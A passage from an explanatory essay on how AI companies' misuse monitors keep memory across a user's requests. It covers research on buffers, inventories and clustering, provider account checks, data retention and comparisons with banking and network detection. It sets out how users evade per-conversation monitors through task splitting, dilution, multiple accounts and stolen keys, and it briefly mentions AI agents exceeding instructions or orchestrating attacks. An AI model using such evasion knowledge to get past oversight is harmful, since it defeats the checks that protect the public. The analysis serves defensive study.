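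The detector gives less weight to common kinds of signal. With at most ten false alarms a day, it found 49% of the attacks. The main simulations each covered only 36 hours, and Canale scored only the last 24, so this figure doesn't show how well the detector would find an attack spread over weeks.

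## Monitors that follow a user across conversations

A monitor that scores each conversation separately starts from zero whenever the user opens a new one. A user can therefore split a harmful task across several conversations, so that none contains enough of it to look harmful, and keep the answers from all of them. Detecting the whole task requires a record of each user's activity that carries over between conversations.

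Such a record soon grows too long for a monitor to reread at every request, so the designer has to decide what to keep. Researchers first faced this problem with image classifiers, which attackers probe with many slightly altered copies of a picture until one fools the classifier. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping each user's queries for a limited period and flagging anyone whose new query closely resembled several old ones. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reported that such defences failed against attackers who adapted to them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analysed why catching more attacks also means flagging more honest users.

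### The 30 most suspicious requests

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested detection on histories of requests to language models. For their benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, they needed questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models can't answer. Only about 1% of the 4,800 questions they generated passed every filter, which left 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity. For comparison, they used questions that leading models answer without objection, taken from a public test of hazardous knowledge. They then broke both kinds into smaller requests, so the detector had to separate harmful from harmless requests on similar subjects.

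Judging the requests one at a time worked badly. The moderation model Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.60 on them, and training it on examples from the benchmark raised this only to 0.76.

The researchers then simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. Honest users sent only harmless requests, while each request from a harmful user had a set chance of being harmful. The researchers lowered that chance to simulate dilution. They assumed the company could trace all of a user's requests to one account.

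Their first defence checked a rolling window of the user's latest requests, always fewer than 100 because the classifier could read only a limited amount of text. It worked well when a large share of a harmful user's requests were harmful. It failed when the user diluted them with many harmless requests, which pushed the older harmful ones out of the window.

The second defence kept a buffer of the 30 requests with the highest suspicion scores in the user's whole history. A language model read them from most to least suspicious and judged the user. Harmless requests can't push out more suspicious ones, however many the user sends. Spice used the same principle when it kept unusual packets for longer than ordinary ones.

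The buffer raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained version of Llama Guard. The larger model was probably better at detecting connections between requests. The figures of 0.71 and 0.76 appear to come from scoring each request separately, so they don't show how much the buffer improved on the rolling window. Even at 0.86, a randomly chosen harmful user would score lower than a randomly chosen honest one about one time in seven.

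Dilution still considerably raised the false-positive rate of every classifier Brown and colleagues tried. If only a few of a user's requests are harmful, harmless ones fill the rest of the buffer, making the buffer look much like an honest user's.

Long histories make the problem worse. If 5% of harmless requests look suspicious, an honest user has about two of them in the buffer after 40 requests and about 20 after 400, and nothing in the buffer shows that the other 380 looked fine. The designer could tell the model how many requests the user has sent in total, but then harmless requests would lower suspicion again, making dilution partly effective.

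### Giving the model the whole history

Current language models can read far more text than Llama Guard could, so a company could give one the user's entire log. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared this approach with two alternatives, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test had 26 attacks, each spread over at least 20 conversations, and 28 harmless histories, half of them designed to resemble attacks. The table shows how many attacks the model detected.

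| What the model read | First set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 |
| A buffer of the 50 most telling messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 |

The first set hardly tests memory, because every attack had at least one conversation that revealed it. For the harder set, another model reworded conversations to look like authorised work, which left 12 of the attacks with no conversation that looked harmful on its own. The full log revealed five of those 12.

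But with the full log the model also missed six attacks that it caught when it read the conversations separately. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, in which a long record of apparently routine work made the few odd conversations look like noise. Even the longest log in the first set took up only about 15% of what the model can read at once, so a larger capacity would not have solved the problem.

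The buffer did best on the harder set, and it raised false alarms on three of the 14 lookalike histories and none of the 14 plain ones. The sample is very small, so detecting 19 out of 26 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 54% to 86%, and detecting 14 out of 26 with a rate from about 35% to 71%. Azarafrooz therefore treats the differences as only a rough indication.

### An inventory that never expires

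A buffer of suspicious messages can still lose a request that looked innocent when it arrived and became important only later. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, keep a record of what the user has obtained instead. Experts first list the components of each harmful task. For a phishing site, which imitates a real one to steal passwords, these might include a login form, an e-mail template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model reads only the AI's answers and marks which components they supplied. The detector adds any new ones to the user's inventory:

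new inventory = old inventory ∪ components from this session

The symbol ∪ means that the new inventory contains everything in either set. Repeated sessions and harmless sessions add nothing, and the inventory never loses a component. The detector flags the user when the inventory holds a chosen share of the components for any one task. Because the detector ignores the requests, a false explanation of why the user wants something makes little difference.

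Isak and Dressman tested three detectors on 336 cases. The detector that judged each session separately found 44.6% of the attacks, the one that kept a buffer of the 20 most suspicious messages found 72.0%, and the inventory found 75.0%. The small gap between the buffer and the inventory widened when the researchers filled the history with repeated messages in a separate test. The buffer's detection rate fell from 59% to 43% as copies filled it, while the inventory's stayed between 62% and 73%.

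About 95% of the cases the inventory flagged were attacks. If half the test cases were attacks, the false-positive rate was around 3.6%. At that rate, on a service where one user in 10,000 is harmful, only about one in 500 flagged users would be harmful.

A record that never expires also puts honest users at growing risk of being flagged. A web developer who gets help with a login form one year, automatic e-mails the next and hosting the year after would end up with much the same inventory as someone building a phishing site. Bro's original scan rule had the same fault. Adding harmless sessions to the attackers' histories hardly affected the inventory's accuracy, but that result doesn't show whether the developer would be flagged.

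The detector also relies on expert lists, so it can find only tasks that someone has already broken down into components. The study covered just two kinds of harm.

### Raising the alarm in time

If the alarm comes after the user has received the last component, the company can only close the account. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore measured both whether a monitor raises an alarm and when it first does so. Its test included 582 harmful tasks that a user had broken into smaller requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. An AI agent carried out each task in a single run, so the monitors needed a memory of that run but not of the user's earlier ones.

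For each harmful task, the researchers marked the stretch between the agent's first commitment to a harmful step and the action that achieved the overall goal. An alarm counted as well timed only if it fell within that stretch. The table gives results for one of the models they used as a monitor. The last two columns allow a false-positive rate of up to 10%.

| What the monitor did | AUROC | Harmful tasks flagged | First alarm well timed |
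|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Read everything so far and judged the requests together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Read everything so far and judged the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quoted the relevant passages, then scored the quotes | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Reading the earlier messages helped the monitors find many more harmful tasks, but most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm in themselves. One of the 21 early alarms the researchers examined came before anything harmful had appeared.

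The timing figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test data. With thresholds set on separate data, the share of well-timed alarms fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

The company loses little from an early alarm that only triggers a closer check, but if the alarm closes the account, the company has acted on a suspicion that the user's next few requests might have cleared up.

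Pramod and colleagues also tested tasks that the agent had refused as soon as they turned harmful. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these tasks with most models. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. But for a company that follows users across conversations, a refused request may still be evidence about the person who made it.

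### Linking requests from different accounts

Each of these records covers only one account or one run, so a user with several accounts can split the evidence among them. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues instead group requests by content, regardless of who sent them.

An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. Software then converts the request into an embedding, places it in the cluster of earlier requests it most resembles, and keeps the most suspicious requests in each cluster. When several of these together score highly enough, or the new request looks fairly suspicious by itself, a language model reads the evidence from the different accounts and decides whether to refuse the request. The software compares new requests with a summary of each cluster instead of with every earlier request, which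 is much faster, so about 99% of requests are barely delayed.

The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks in ordinary traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, both with about 1.5% false positives.

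To catch 85% of attacks in the heavier traffic, the new monitor had to interrupt 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.0% for the ordinary one. That is still 43,000 interruptions per million harmless conversations. The new monitor's advantage also shrank as harmless traffic grew, and on a large public service, harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in a hundred.

For two months, six people who could see the monitor's workings tried to defeat it. They found that related requests sometimes landed in different clusters, which delayed review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused many false alarms. The researchers changed the design to draw evidence from several related clusters, remove duplicates and show the language model only the most suspicious examples. They say the monitor helps against attacks spread over many accounts but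 does not solve the problem.

### What OpenAI discloses about account checks

Companies publish much less about their own monitors than researchers do about experimental ones. OpenAI's help page on additional safety checks, written for its GPT-5.6 models, is one of the clearer accounts of how a deployed system treats past behaviour. The current exchange can trigger the checks, and so can a high volume of recent requests that look risky for cybersecurity or biology. In the second case, the checks may run on every request from the account, even those on unrelated subjects. OpenAI also planned to apply them across ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so that activity in one could affect the other.

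These account-level checks are temporary. They end once their period has run out and recent activity no longer meets OpenAI's criteria, but new risky activity can extend that period. The rule resembles the version of Bro in which each new failed connection postponed the reset. It doesn't cover when OpenAI deletes the underlying records, and other monitors may well look further back.

Much of the burden falls on honest specialists. A security researcher whose work keeps looking risky could keep extending the period, and telling OpenAI that one response was wrong does not immediately lift the checks. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page about the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex model, said the company planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. Request-level checks would spare those users the effects of their history but would also lose the evidence it provides. The help page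 for the later models still describes both kinds of check.

OpenAI can limit access for businesses that build on its models when suspicious activity passes unpublished thresholds. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if a business assigns each user an identifier, OpenAI can limit a single user after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation. For businesses that have arranged for OpenAI not to retain their data, it adds checks on individual requests. It can still limit their access after repeated suspicious activity, so it evidently keeps some kind of count.

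### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the same period it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans.

Those reversals amount to about 0.4% of the bans and 11% of the appeals. The share of bans that were mistaken is probably higher than 0.4%, because many people who lose an account unfairly will open another or use a competitor instead of appealing. It may be lower than 11%, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. As with the IRS seizures, the challenges people bring are a poor guide to how many decisions were wrong.

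The totals also don't separate bans for accumulated evidence from bans for a single act or for using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In child-safety cases, a single act is usually enough for a ban. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of such cases to the US clearing house in those six months. About 84% of them came from comparing uploaded files with databases of known abuse images, which requires no record of the user's earlier conversations.

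Threat reports give a better idea of where a monitor's memory matters. In a spying campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers divided their work against about 30 targets into small tasks that looked innocent. Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. It then banned the accounts involved.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it also looks for unusual spikes in an account's activity and compares its own records with outside reports of threats. Both methods can expose an offender whose individual requests look ordinary, but looking for spikes is much less likely to catch someone who works slowly.

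Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't represent typical misuse, and the report can't include operations that nobody found. In some of the reported cases, criminals used keys stolen from other customers. Requests made with a stolen key appear in the honest customer's record, so that customer may face restrictions for someone else's acts. The customer's ordinary requests may also hide the criminal's, unless the monitor detects a sudden change.

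### When a banned user comes back

A ban is usually the most severe action a company can take by itself. But if the banned person opens a new account and the company does not link it to the old one, that person starts again with a clean record.

The most serious known example is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, Canada. In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a column for a South Korean news site, the lawyer 정 (2026) writes that OpenAI suspended an account in June 2025 over activity related to gun violence but did not tell the police, and that the account's user killed eight people in February 2026. According to an investigation summarised in MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), the attacker continued to use ChatGPT after the ban.

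OpenAI says the conversations justified suspending the account but did not meet its higher internal standard for contacting the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the police. Victims, their families and the provincial government have sued the company. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI was liable or whether a report to the police would have prevented the attack.

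Companies can make new accounts harder to get. Anthropic has defences against fraudulent account creation, though it gives no details. In early November 2026, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or a payment card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. The article also describes a wave of bans a few days later, which OpenAI had not explained. Many of the banned accounts had apparently been shared or resold, but some people said they had lost accounts that only they used.

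Limits like these make accounts harder to replace, and Chen and colleagues judged their 2019 defence by counting how many accounts an attacker would lose before succeeding. Brown and colleagues made a similar point about language models in 2025. Someone who keeps changing accounts has to establish each one and perhaps find new payment details, and the changes may look unusual. But losing accounts deters an offender only if the loss is large compared with what they stand to gain. A spammer may give up after losing a few accounts, while a government's spies can probably keep going after losing many.

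Isak and Dressman suggest recording evidence against payment methods, devices or internet addresses instead of accounts, but they have not tested this. Internet addresses look like the weakest choice because attackers can easily change them with botnets and residential proxies. Payment methods and devices are harder to change, but families and colleagues share them, so evidence against one person could count against another.

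### Identity checks for trusted users

Banks identify every customer, but OpenAI's documented identity checks are mainly for people who want more access than an ordinary account gives. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, security professionals can verify their identity, and organisations can apply for their staff. Eligible biologists at approved organisations may be able to apply for a similar arrangement.

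Trusted access addresses a problem that a longer memory can't solve, which is that a toxicologist's honest questions keep looking alarming. If the company knows who the person is and what work they do, it can judge their requests against what is normal for that work.

OpenAI's approval covers only a particular person or organisation, project, model and product, and approved businesses cannot extend it to their customers. The most specialised cyber models require a separate approval, and customers must list the internet addresses from which they will use GPT-6 Cyber. Other safeguards still apply, because an approved user can misuse the model or lose control of the account.

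Offenders have no reason to apply for verification if an ordinary account already gives them what they need, but many honest users will also stay unverified because they prefer not to identify themselves. OpenAI acknowledged this when it said that trusted access would not suit everyone. A monitor therefore can't treat the lack of verification as evidence of bad intent.

### Sharing evidence between providers

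A user can also split a task between companies, so that no single company has a record of all of it. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from the cases in its September 2026 report with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Its published case studies also describe offenders' methods and tools in enough detail for other companies to look for the same signs.

Like banks' inquiries about customers they suspect, this kind of sharing begins only after one company has recognised an offender. It can stop that person from moving to a competitor, but it won't uncover a task divided among companies that each saw nothing suspicious.

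Databases of known abuse images avoid this problem because a company can check a file against them without knowing what the user has done elsewhere. This works because copies of an image can be matched automatically. A similar list of known requests would miss many offenders, because two people can ask for the same harmful information in entirely different words. It would also flag many honest users, because a request that forms part of a harmful task may be identical to one from a student.

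## Where the comparison with networks and banks holds and where it fails

Network defenders and banks benefited from conditions that AI companies may not share. For example, most scanners need many probes, and US law punishes customers who split deposits to avoid a report. Where such a condition is missing, a countermeasure that worked against scanners or launderers may do little against someone misusing an AI model.

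### How many acts an offender needs

Scanners need many probes because most addresses have no host behind them, and the 2011 botnet sent roughly 5 billion. Launderers also need many transactions, since someone with $1 million in cash has to make at least 100 to avoid a currency transaction report, and more cash usually arrives the next month. Spreading out that many acts takes a long time, so Kang and colleagues could judge a detector by how much time and how many addresses it forces an attacker to use.

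A person who wants an AI model's help to cause harm may need only a few answers. Brown and colleagues cite press reports about a man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, questions a hobby shooter might also ask.

Answers also stay useful for longer than scan results, which go out of date as computers join and leave a network. An explanation of a chemical reaction is still correct a year later, so someone who wants it may lose very little by waiting.

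Adding up evidence helps less when an offender needs only a few requests. In the earlier example, Wald's test accuses someone once the combined evidence reaches 1,000 to 1. If an offender makes 50 requests, each needs to be only about 1.15 times as likely to come from an offender as from an honest user, because 1.15 multiplied by itself 50 times is about 1,000. If the offender makes five requests, each has to be about four times as likely. A few ordinary-looking questions may never provide evidence that strong, however long the monitor keeps a record of them.

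Plenty of misuse does need volume, though. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists some kinds that become visible only across many requests, including state-sponsored espionage, data extortion and sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

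An operation like that needs the model's help repeatedly, and often quickly, since a victim may notice the intrusion and change the passwords. Slowing down puts these offenders at a disadvantage, as it does someone scanning for a newly announced flaw. The comparison is much weaker for people who want only a little information.

### Adding up facts and adding up estimates

Network defenders and banks work from facts they can check, such as whether a connection failed or how much cash was deposited. They can usually trust these records, though they can still draw the wrong conclusion from them, as network defenders did with file-sharing programs. Most misuse monitors instead add up scores, each of which is a classifier's estimate of how harmful a piece of text looks.

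Some errors in these estimates cancel out over time and others don't. Suppose a classifier's scores vary at random around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and are also 0.05 too high on average for a toxicologist, because the classifier reacts to the names of poisons. After n requests, the toxicologist's total is too high by about

0.05n, give or take 0.1√n

After 100 requests, the total is 5, give or take 1. The random errors have mostly cancelled out, but the systematic error has grown with every request. A longer record therefore produces stronger apparent evidence against this honest user.

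Scores also depend on the classifier that produced them. If a company replaces its classifier, it may not be able to compare old scores with new ones, whereas a failed connection recorded in 2005 means the same thing today.

Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor, thinks the lack of context is a bigger problem than the classifier. He points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that people use violent language with chatbots when they write crime novels, play games or vent frustration. Professionals who assess threats also look at someone's psychiatric or criminal history and access to weapons. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, police had answered several mental-health calls at the attacker's home and had once seized firearms there, while OpenAI had only the conversations.

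Banks are better informed, because they have verified the customer's identity and often have years of account history. But a conversation, unlike packets or deposits, can include the user's explanation of what a request is for. The explanation may be false, but the monitor can compare it with the user's other requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that seeing several interactions together helps distinguish legitimate activity from misuse. If so, a longer record could clear some honest users as well as expose offenders.

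### What a monitor can read again

If a detector has stored only a count, defenders can't reinterpret it when they learn about a new warning sign. Network operators who keep detailed logs can reexamine them, as Javed and Paxson did with eight years of login records. But those records show little more than who tried to log in, when, and whether it worked.

Stored conversations contain far more information than network logs or bank deposit records. If a company discovers that an odd question from three weeks ago was part of an attack, it can look for other users who asked something similar. It can also run a better classifier over every conversation it still has. This may be the greatest advantage AI monitors have over the older detectors, but it lasts only as long as the company keeps the text.

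The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI kept in late 2026, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *Covered Models* and OpenAI's developer documentation.

| Service | Ordinary text | Flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | Usually until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to two years, and classifier scores up to seven |
| Anthropic's most capable models, standard business terms | 30 days | Longer during a safety investigation |
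| OpenAI's developer service, standard monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
| OpenAI's developer service, zero data retention | Not kept after processing | Not kept, except images of suspected child abuse |

Companies keep flagged text longest because they may need it for an investigation, and they delete businesses' unflagged text first. But rechecking old text with a better classifier would help most with requests that looked innocent at the time, and the text still available would be mainly what the old classifier flagged.

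The two retention limits for flagged Claude conversations also create a problem for users. The classifier's score can remain for five years after the text is deleted. During that time, Anthropic could know that a conversation once looked suspicious but be unable to check whether the classifier was right.

### Privacy limits on the record

Many business customers had zero data retention contracts, under which the provider kept none of their text. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule, in force since June 9, 2026, normally applies even to these customers when they use its most capable models. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter.

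Anthropic acknowledged in September that some of the customers who objected operate under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. It had expected the policy to be unpopular. Its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), warned of real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". About a week after the risk report, OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to monitor related requests without keeping customers' text itself.

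Privacy rules don't always forbid storage. OpenAI lets organisations that have signed its health-care agreement process patients' data under some arrangements that retain it. Promises to clients can be as much of an obstacle as the law, because a company that has told its clients that no outsider will store their data can't accept a provider's 30-day log. Customers also need approval for special retention terms before OpenAI will store their data in a region outside the United States.

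OpenAI calls its system Private Safety Processing. Anthropic announced its equivalent, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September and released it as a public beta in November 2026. Both can look for patterns in text that stays in the customer's cloud storage. When OpenAI's system finds one, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the problem but doesn't see the conversation. Anthropic's system creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. According to Pogorelec, the Safety Case contains no prompts or responses.

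These systems restore some of the memory that zero retention removed, but they limit what human investigators can do with it. OpenAI's staff can't compare conversations from two customers, so they must rely on the automated signals or on what the customers choose to share. However, a customer's own security team probably knows much better than an AI company whether an employee had a good reason for a request.

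Individuals have less choice about whether their data is kept, since OpenAI's zero-retention terms don't cover its consumer plans, free or paid. The law requires banks to identify customers and report suspicious activity, whatever customers would prefer, but AI companies have to negotiate with the customers they monitor over keeping much of their record.

### Secrecy and the right to object

Banks have to keep SARs secret so that suspects get no warning. Under federal regulation (eCFR), a bank subpoenaed for a SAR must refuse to hand it over and tell FinCEN about the request. Secrecy can also protect the customer, because SARs are generally "unproven reports" (FinCEN, 2010).

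AI companies can't hide a refusal from the user who receives it. OpenAI may also show a message saying that a request needs additional safety checks or that the content can't be shown. Older wording, which OpenAI says some versions may still use, says that the user's conversations have "multiple flags" for possible cybersecurity or biological risk. That reveals more, because it shows users that the monitoring covers their earlier requests as well as the latest one.

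Dishonest users can learn from such messages, and OpenAI lists repeated probing of safeguards among the threats it wants to detect. But probing a monitor that keeps a record is risky, because each refused request may add to the evidence against the user. A bank customer, by contrast, can look up the $10,000 threshold without making the bank suspicious.

Honest AI users need the messages more than honest bank customers do. A SAR doesn't itself freeze an account or take any money, so a customer who never hears about a mistaken one may lose nothing. A refusal or loss of access affects the user immediately, and a user who doesn't know the reason can't explain the misunderstanding. OpenAI therefore suggests that users with permitted requests try again with a narrower scope, and that users repeatedly blocked by mistake send its support staff the exact message and a short description of the task.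 Developers can ask OpenAI to restore their access before a seven-day restriction ends.

Privacy can make appeals harder. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's staff can't read the text that caused an alert, so a customer who wants to prove that the work was legitimate may have to share some of that text. A law firm might be unable to do that without breaking a promise to its client.

The new monitoring systems also give some suspects more warning than a bank could. Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer organisation. That makes sense when the offender is an outsider with stolen credentials, an employee misusing the model, or an AI agent that has gone beyond its instructions. But if the organisation itself is the offender, it learns from the alert that it has been noticed. OpenAI can move a customer from zero-retention terms to stricter ones, which let its staff keep and read flagged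 text, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it must first notify the customer in writing.

A reasonable compromise is to tell people what happened to their access and how to object, but not which combination of requests caused it. OpenAI's published explanations come close to this. The banks' argument for secrecy is stronger in cases that might end in a police investigation, because a warning could help the person destroy evidence or find another service.

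### No offence of splitting up requests

Structuring is illegal even if the money was lawfully obtained and the deposits are spread over several days. Splitting up requests to an AI system does not appear to be an offence in itself. Someone who does so to commit fraud or break into a computer may be guilty of those crimes, but prosecutors would have to prove the fraud or the break-in. The provider can close the account of a user who breaks its rules, but the user may open another.

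Writing such a law would be difficult. The offence of structuring depends on a reporting duty with a fixed threshold, so a law against splitting up AI requests would first need a comparable rule for users to evade. It would also have to distinguish offenders from the many people who ask a chatbot for help one small step at a time because that is the easiest way to work.

AI companies do have some reporting duties. For example, OpenAI notes that the law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. The duty to report threats of violence is less settled, at least in Canada. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, wrote that no clear legal framework requires AI companies to alert the authorities to potentially dangerous behaviour. A federal bill introduced in June 2026 would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis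 procedures for self-harm, suicide and violence. An advocate quoted in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) thought the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues for a mandatory reporting law but accepts that police visits to people who have done nothing wrong could frighten them and end in serious harm. It proposes having experts screen the conversations first, which would reduce that risk but not remove it. It also concedes that a law might not settle hard cases such as Tumbler Ridge, where it was unclear whether the threat was credible and imminent.

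Diab expects that companies with a legal duty to report would report too much to protect themselves, and that people would stop discussing difficult feelings with chatbots. Others have suggested an independent agency that would receive the reports and decide which to pass on, much as Canada's financial intelligence agency does with banks' reports. Diab accepts that this could reduce over-reporting, but the agency would still depend on companies scanning private conversations and receive fragments without context.

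The banks' record supports Diab's first worry. Their reports of structuring rarely led to prosecutions for structuring, and a threat of violence is harder to recognise than a series of deposits just under $10,000.

### Users who can go elsewhere

Someone who wants to break into a particular network has to probe that network. Launderers have more freedom, but every US bank applies the same reporting rules, so switching banks helps them less. Some can avoid banks and money transmitters, as launderers probably did when they switched to couriers after the 1996 order on cash sent to Colombia.

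A person whom one AI company refuses can try another company, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own equipment without the developer watching. A monitor is therefore useful only if the monitored model helps more than the alternatives. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues measure this difference, which they call misuse uplift:

uplift = success rate with the monitored model − success rate with a weak, unguarded model

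Suppose a monitored model would help offenders succeed at a task 70% of the time. If they could succeed 60% of the time by using an unguarded model instead, a perfect monitor could lower their success rate by only 10 percentage points. If they could succeed only 5% of the time with the unguarded model, the monitor could lower it by 65 points.

Brown and colleagues found that most models, including weak ones, could do more than 80% of the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks in a popular older benchmark, so monitoring a stronger model would do little to prevent that kind of harm. They chose their own questions partly because weak models got them wrong, and on those questions help from a strong model made a large difference.

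That result is becoming outdated, because the two models the researchers used to define "weak" date from 2024 and open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. Tasks that once required a monitored model may no longer require one, while each new generation of monitored models can help with harder tasks. A company that wants to know where monitoring still matters has to repeat the comparison regularly.

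Someone may also need the monitored model for only the hardest parts of a task and do the rest with an open model. The company then sees only some of the requests the task involves, and keeping records for longer can't recover the others.

Honest customers can leave too, as Anthropic feared when it introduced its storage rule. An AI company might well lose business to a rival that keeps data for less time, whereas a bank that watches its customers closely doesn't have to worry that a competitor will offer to file no reports. Competition can therefore limit how far back any one AI monitor can look.

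### The strongest case against the comparison

The best argument against the comparison with banks and networks is that their detectors look for acts that have already happened. A scanner has sent the probes, and a customer who splits deposits to avoid a report has already committed an offence. Someone who asks an AI model a worrying series of questions may never act on them. Diab argues that a duty to report violent threats would require AI companies to predict crimes, which they have neither the training nor the information to do. On this view, the comparison is harmful as well as inaccurate, because it makes long records and routine reports to the authorities look like normal precautions.

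This objection is strong against treating an AI company like a bank when the company decides whether to call the police, but weaker against using the older fields to understand how a monitor's memory works. A score that fades loses old evidence whether it measures failed connections or dangerous questions, and in either case most alarms are false when offenders are rare. Both results follow from the arithmetic, regardless of what the offender wants.

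Another problem with the objection is that an AI company has to decide whether to give the next answer, while a bank can accept a suspicious deposit and leave the rest to investigators. The company can withhold a dangerous answer without concluding that the user is a criminal, much as a pharmacist can refuse to sell an unusual quantity of a drug. The user's earlier requests are relevant to that decision even when they are far too weak as evidence to justify a report to the police. If the company is wrong, an honest user loses an answer and can ask for a review, which is a much smaller harm than a police visit.
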